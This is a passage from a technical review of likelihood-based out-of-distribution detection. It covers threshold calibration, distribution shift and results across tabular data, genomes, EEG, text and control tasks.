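Mendiratta, Weitz and Duarte (2026), in *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow*, measured how well this works for a generative outlier detector. Their flow models the showers of energy that single photons leave in a simulated particle detector. The outliers are showers from a hypothetical particle that decays into two photons. They set a separate threshold for each of five energy ranges, using about 6,000 held-out photons per range, to give a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

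Across five trained flows and 40 random divisions of the photons into calibration and test sets, the actual rate averaged 0.090%, with a standard deviation of 0.025 percentage points. That spread is about what we would expect from the sample sizes, since only the five or six highest scores in each range determine its threshold.

They also tried a threshold derived from theory. If the flow were perfect, it would turn each photon shower into 504 independent Gaussian numbers, and sums of their squares would follow a known distribution. A threshold from that distribution, adjusted for the number of regions tested, gave six times the intended false alarm rate. The distribution fitted well for typical photons but not for the most extreme ones, which matter most when the false alarm rate must be low.

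The same experiment shows that a score with a controlled false alarm rate can still miss almost all outliers. For heavy particles that decay at the front of the detector, the flow's likelihood caught 0.6% of the outliers at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. A score that used the same flow to find unusual values in small regions caught 96.4%. The likelihood adds up contributions from the whole shower, so normal variation elsewhere hides a difference confined to a few cells.

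Bomatter and colleagues also claim that their latent-space test strictly controls false alarms. They use half of the held-out inliers to put the test's two statistics on a common scale and the other half to calibrate the combined score. On CIFAR-10 test images, the actual false alarm rate closely followed the intended one across thresholds.

Their formal guarantee is much weaker than this result. With n held-out inliers, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the false alarm rate is at most

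α + 4√(ln(4/δ) / n) + √(ln(2/δ) / n)

For the 5,000 images in their CIFAR-10 validation set, α = 5% and δ = 5%, this gives a limit of 19.6%. The bound is looser than necessary because, once the first half of the images has fixed the score, the ranking argument applies to the second half alone. That half has 2,500 images, so the standard error around a 5% rate is only about 0.4 percentage points.

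### Likelihoods have no common scale

Unlike a raw likelihood, a conformal p-value means the same thing for every model. An image that takes 3.3 bits per dimension is more likely than average under Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow, which averaged 3.464 on CIFAR-10, but less likely than average under Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh's PixelCNN, which averaged 3.12. The number alone doesn't show whether the image is unusual, so a threshold set for one model is useless for the other. Some models also give an exact likelihood, while others give only a lower bound.

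Preprocessing can have a larger effect than the choice of model. Dividing all pixel values by 256 lowers every figure by 8 bits per dimension. This leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a detector that still used the old threshold would accept everything. Changing the resolution changes the total log-likelihood because there are more or fewer values to add up. Dividing by the number of values doesn't fully correct for this, since neighbouring pixels in an enlarged photograph are more alike and so easier to predict.

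Such mismatches can be hard to notice. Mendiratta and colleagues found one in the public code for an earlier detector. By default, the code trained part of the flow on one transformation of the energies but computed likelihoods with another. Its output still looked like log-likelihoods but no longer described the data on which the flow had trained. Mendiratta and colleagues retrained that part of the flow, using the same transformation for both steps.

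### When the inliers change

Calibration assumes that future inliers will resemble the held-out ones. If inlier scores follow a bell curve and later rise by half a standard deviation, a 5% false alarm rate becomes 12.6%, and a 0.1% rate becomes 0.48%. The rate grows by a larger factor at the stricter threshold because that threshold lies further out in the tail.

Real changes can be far more damaging. Mendiratta and colleagues used photons that all entered the particle detector at the same point. When they moved the showers sideways by 80 millimetres and left the photons otherwise the same, the outlier detector flagged more than 99.9% of the showers at a threshold meant to flag 0.1%. They also moved showers by 2.5 millimetres and back, which left them in place but blurred them slightly through interpolation. This blurring alone raised the share flagged to between 46% and 61%, depending on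 the flow.

Inlier scores can drift even within a single normal run. Mittag and colleagues tested a detector that had an AUROC of 0.901 when they compared scores after a fault with scores before it. It also had an AUROC of 0.812 when there was no fault, because its scores rose towards the end of a normal flight. When they compared faulty and normal flights at the same time steps, its AUROC fell to 0.539, close to chance.

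Araz and Spannowsky show how such a change can produce a false discovery. Physicists often look for a new particle as an excess of unusual events in one range of mass, and calibrate their detector on neighbouring ranges. In a test on public simulated data, a classifier's scores had become correlated with mass, so ordinary events in the range of interest looked more unusual than the calibration events. Ordinary events alone therefore produced an apparent excess of about 46 standard deviations. Reweighting the calibration events removed the excess.

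Araz and Spannowsky point out that the p-values of new inliers should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they clearly are not, the calibration no longer holds. This check requires recent inputs known to be inliers, which a user may have to label by hand.

In some applications, the alarm is meant to detect a change in the inputs. In *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025) used an autoregressive model's likelihood to decide when a system that predicts weld quality needed retraining. They chose the threshold that maximized Youden's J on validation data, where J is the share of the system's errors caught minus the share of its correct predictions flagged. J does not depend on how common errors are relative to correct predictions. For the bell-curve detector above, maximizing J would select the 5% threshold, at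 which 84% of alarms are false if outliers make up 1% of inputs.

The welding test nevertheless measured whether acting on the alarms helped, which AUROC can't do. The alarms triggered retraining at 17 of 53 stages of changing welding conditions, which reduced the need for labelled welds by 68%. During stages 10 to 15, the system did worse than one retrained at every stage, but after stage 20 it performed about as well.

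## Do the same problems arise outside natural images?

Most of the failures described so far involve small photographs, which consist of thousands of strongly correlated values. Tables, genomes, brain signals and text differ from photographs in the number of values, how strongly those values are correlated, or both.

### Tables

In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) ran the plain likelihood test on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a standard anomaly detection benchmark. They trained NICE, an early constant-volume flow, on half of each dataset's inliers and tested it on the other half and all the outliers. Its AUROC averaged 0.858, the highest of 14 methods, and fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast (0.465).

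A low AUROC can also mean that a dataset is hard for every detector. Kim and colleagues therefore count a likelihood as misleading only if two conditions hold:

1. More than a share β of the other detectors have a higher AUROC than the flow.
2. Each of those detectors beats the flow by more than γ.

Glow's result on CIFAR-10 against SVHN meets both conditions. The result on Yeast does not. Only seven of the 13 other detectors beat the flow there, one of them by just 0.0002, and eight of the 13 also scored below 0.5. None of the 47 datasets counted as a failure with β between 8/13 and 12/13 and γ between 0.3 and 0.6.

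The second condition is too lenient. If twelve detectors scored 0.95, one scored 0.07 and the flow scored 0.06, the one bad detector would be enough to keep the flow from counting as a failure. But the conclusion does not depend on this condition, since no detector beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any table. That margin is better evidence than the search over thresholds, which could not have found a failure at γ = 0.3 or above.

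The evidence that the flow is the best detector for tables is weaker. The comparison leaves out plain nearest neighbours, which did well on tables in the studies by Škvára and colleagues. Kim and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its average AUROC on the same 47 datasets, although each method used the same settings on every dataset, which left little room for tuning.

They explain the result partly by dimension, since most of the tables have fewer than 100 features. A simplified version of their argument treats the features as independent. Suppose each feature raises an outlier's log-likelihood above an inlier's by m on average, with standard deviation s. Over d features, the difference averages dm and has a standard deviation of s√d, so

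AUROC ≈ Φ(−√d · m/s)

Adding features moves the AUROC further from 0.5, whether each feature raises or lowers the outlier's log-likelihood. If m/s is 0.1 and each feature raises the log-likelihood, the AUROC is 0.38 with 10 features, 0.16 with 100 and practically 0 with 3,072. If each feature lowers it by the same amount, the AUROC is 0.62, 0.84 and nearly 1 for the same numbers of features.

To test this on images, Kim and colleagues reduced them to between 30 and 1,024 approximately independent components and trained RealNVP flows on these. The table lists the AUROCs.

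| Inliers | Outliers | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.998 | 0.972 | 0.948 |

Every AUROC moved towards 0.5 as the number of components fell, but no reversed pair's AUROC rose above 0.5. Low dimension can therefore explain why a reversal would be mild in tabular data, but not why the likelihood test works so well there. The test can only work that well if the outliers are less likely than the inliers, which is probably true of many tabular outliers because they have values that are rare among inliers.

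The other explanation is that features in a table are less correlated than pixels. Kim and colleagues estimated how many directions the data really vary in, as a share of the number of features. The share was at most 2% for four image datasets, and 70% for a table of gamma-ray telescope measurements. Among the 28 tables on which the flow ranked third or lower, 82% had a share below one half, but this is weak evidence without the same figure for the other 19. A flow can also work well when the share is low. Features that a pretrained network extracts from CIFAR-10 vary in about 23 directions out of 512, or 4.5%, yet a flow on those features had an AUROC of 0.953.

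The typicality test, a correction designed for images that also flags unusually high likelihoods, did worse on the tables than the plain likelihood by every overall measure. Kim and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for tables with very many or strongly correlated features, such as those in genomics.

### Bacterial genomes

A classifier that identifies bacteria from DNA will encounter uncatalogued bacteria, and it may confidently assign them to a known class. Ren and colleagues built a genomics benchmark around this problem. They used ten genera discovered before 2011, including *Salmonella* and *Staphylococcus*, as inliers. They used 60 genera discovered between 2011 and 2016 as validation outliers and 60 discovered later as test outliers. They cut every genome into pieces of 250 letters.

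Splitting by date avoids some of the flaws of the usual dataset pairs. A genus discovered after 2016 cannot be one of the training classes. The test inliers are genomes from the ten old genera that were also released after 2016, so a detector cannot separate inliers from outliers by sequencing date.

An autoregressive model of bacterial DNA detected outliers by likelihood with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on a sequence's GC-content, the share of its letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. Entropy may be part of the reason. If all four letters are equally common, each takes 2 bits to encode. At a GC-content of 75%, with G and C equally common and likewise A and T, each takes 1.81 bits on average. A model that infers the composition from earlier letters could therefore save about 47 bits over 250 letters without using any other information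 about the organism.

The background model described earlier suits this problem well. For DNA, the researchers trained it on sequences with randomly mutated letters. Mutating 10% of the letters lowers a GC-content of 75% only to about 72%, but a pattern of 20 letters stays unchanged just 12% of the time. The background model therefore learns composition much better than longer patterns. Dividing the original model's likelihood by the background model's raised the AUROC to 0.732, and to 0.755 after the researchers also tuned a penalty on large weights.

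This is a real improvement, but far smaller than the one the same method brought on images. The new genera are scattered across the same family tree as the old ones, and those genetically closest to the old ones were generally the hardest to detect. Other methods also did worse on the genomes. The Mahalanobis distance on a classifier's features, for example, scored 0.942 on FashionMNIST against MNIST but only 0.525 on the genomes. An engineer who picked a detector by its results on images could end up with one that does little better than chance on DNA.

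### Brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026) used two-second EEG segments from 19 channels, sampled 100 times a second. Each segment has 3,800 values, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 image, and neighbouring values are related, as in a photograph.

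They trained one flow-matching model on hospital recordings and computed four scores from it: likelihood, typicality, density-of-states estimation, and the latent-space test that they had helped develop for images. Density-of-states estimation here combined the log-likelihood with its two parts, the latent density and the volume term. They made outliers by altering the test recordings in ways that could happen by accident, such as a wrong sampling rate or swapped electrodes, so the outliers came from the same patients as the inliers.

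| Change to the recording | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Latent-space test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled at 200 Hz instead of 100 | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz weakened | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |
| Frequencies above 45 Hz weakened | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.505 | 0.822 |
| Frequencies below 8 Hz weakened | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
| Two channels swapped | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.754 |
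| All channels shuffled | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| All channels measured against one electrode | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 |

The reversal seen with images also occurs here. The changes in the first two rows make a recording smoother, and nearly all the smoothest recordings ranked as more normal by likelihood than the originals. Kim and Yoon did the counterpart with images when they lowered the likelihood of house-number images by adding noise. The segments with the highest likelihood had completely flat channels. More training data made the likelihood test worse at detecting the wrong sampling rate.

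Typicality and density of states caught strong smoothing because it made the likelihood unusually high. They were near chance when the change was mild or removed only slow waves, presumably because the likelihood then shifted by less than it normally varies between segments. Results also differed between hospitals. On a second dataset, density of states scored 0.943 at detecting weakened frequencies above 30 Hz, compared with 0.644 on the first, but only 0.626 at detecting weakened slow waves.

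Bomatter and Gouk also checked whether the alarms would help a classifier that separates normal from abnormal EEGs. Its accuracy was 80.5% on the original recordings and 67.5% when they added the versions with the wrong sampling rate. Rejecting inputs with the latent-space test brought accuracy back to 80.7%, though the test also rejected 1.5% of the good recordings. Rejecting inputs on which the classifier had low confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%.

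They were more cautious about using one EEG dataset as outliers for the other. One set of labels concerns abnormal EEGs and the other dementia, so a patient from either dataset could have belonged to both. The latent-space test scored 0.740 with one dataset as the outliers and below 0.55 when the two were swapped, which could simply mean that one dataset covers a wider range of patients.

### Text

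For text, the result depends on whether the style or the topic changes. Arora, Huang and He compared two detectors in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021). One used the likelihood from GPT-2, a language model they fine-tuned on the inliers, and the other used a classifier's confidence. They averaged the log-likelihood over the tokens (the words or word fragments that the model predicts) because the total depends strongly on length. Each additional token can only lower the total, so a long ordinary review can have a lower total log-likelihood than a short strange one. Images of a fixed size do not have this problem.

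To check difficulty, they also trained a simple classifier on word counts from both inliers and outliers. The table shows some of their AUROCs. SNLI, MNLI and RTE contain pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether one follows from the other.

| Inliers | Outliers | Likelihood | Confidence | Word counts, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | 0.602 | 0.789 | 0.720 |
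| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other categories | 0.754 | 0.888 | 0.996 |
| Movie reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.987 | 0.575 | 0.998 |
| SNLI | RTE | 0.946 | 0.787 | 0.998 |
| MNLI | RTE | 0.680 | 0.765 | 0.967 |
| MNLI | Pairs that differ by an antonym | 0.045 | 0.553 | 0.973 |
| MNLI | Pairs padded with a repeated phrase | 0.196 | 0.516 | 1.000 |

Confidence did better than likelihood on both tests with new topics, while likelihood did better on 11 of 12 tests with a new style or source. Word counts separated the two datasets in all 12 of those tests with an AUROC of at least 0.967, so a detector can score high on them without understanding the text, just as it can score high on SVHN without recognizing objects.

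Flagging some of the outliers that the likelihood detector caught would also be useless. It caught nearly all the business reviews, but a classifier trained on movie reviews judged their sentiment correctly 94.4% of the time, slightly more often than for new movie reviews. Flagging would be useful for RTE, where the SNLI classifier's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%.

The last two rows of the table resemble the problem with simple images. If the second sentence nearly repeats the first, the model can predict most of it, so the text gets a high likelihood however odd it is. Arora and colleagues point out that an attacker could use repetition to get past a likelihood-based detector.

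Later work with language models also compares two likelihoods. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) divides the likelihood from a fine-tuned model by the likelihood from the same model before fine-tuning, and reports that this works surprisingly well without extra training. The original model has learned from a wide range of text, so it is a natural choice for the general model. Repetition in a text should raise both likelihoods, so its effect on the ratio should largely cancel.

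*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) provides evidence from a related task, distinguishing AI-written text from human writing. A score based on absolute likelihood wrongly singled out informal human writing, with an AUROC of 0.78, where 0.5 would mean no bias. Correcting for the likelihood expected under a reference model lowered this to 0.51, and the effect held for three sizes of GPT-2. But as with images, the correction that helped with one kind of input made the score worse at detecting another, in this case text from different AI generators.

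Other researchers apply detectors to embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) benchmarks detectors on embeddings from models such as LLaMA-3 and Mistral. Detectors can still fail on embeddings. When Kim and colleagues trained flows on the text embeddings in ADBench, the likelihood scored 0.759 on news articles but 0.501 on IMDB movie reviews. Under their measure, the IMDB result is not a failure because the other detectors did little better, but a user would still have no working detector.

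### Control tasks

In the spacecraft-landing benchmark of Mittag and colleagues, a detector scored 0.81 on flights with no fault. The detector, which is not a generative model, finds similar moments in normal flights and measures how quickly the current flight diverges from them. The high score was an artefact of the labels, which marked every step after the first third of a flight as anomalous.

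Using only the time since launch as the outlier score would do even better. Every step after the cutoff would score higher than every step before it, so the AUROC would be 1. Comparing faulty and normal flights at the same time steps would lower it to 0.5.

The bias affected other detectors too, and not always in their favour. On flights without faults, five of the other seven scored between 0.64 and 0.68. A classical density estimate scored 0.376, so its outlier scores tended to fall during a normal flight. Labels based on time would make that detector look worse than it is.

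Mittag and colleagues also report a simpler adjustment, which subtracts the AUROC on normal flights from the raw AUROC and adds 0.5. They are right to use it only as a diagnostic. For the detector that predicts the next state, it would lower the raw AUROC from 0.935 to about 0.77, whereas the comparison at matching times gave 0.874. A detector that scores 0.67 on normal flights could not exceed 0.83 after this adjustment, even if it separated faulty flights perfectly.

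### Which problems depend on the kind of data?

Reversed likelihoods arise when outliers are much easier to predict than inliers, and they become severe when each example has many values over which the difference can add up. Smoothed EEG recordings and repetitive text meet both conditions, but tabular data rarely does. An engineer with a new kind of data can test for the problem without any real outliers by smoothing some inliers, or repeating parts of them, and checking whether their likelihood rises.

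The effect of length arises only when inputs differ in length, and the stopwatch problem arises only when the data are in time order. The choice of coordinates matters for tables as well as images, since replacing incomes with their logarithms can change how the rows rank by density. This problem doesn't arise for DNA sequences, because the model gives each sequence a probability rather than a density.

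Problems with the evaluation itself arise with any kind of data. Outliers can overlap with the training classes in both photographs and patients' recordings, and in both, most alarms are false when outliers are rare. The strongest evidence that tuning can change the ranking of detectors came from tabular data, where the likelihood test works well. The proof that no score beats chance against every outlier does not assume that the data are images.
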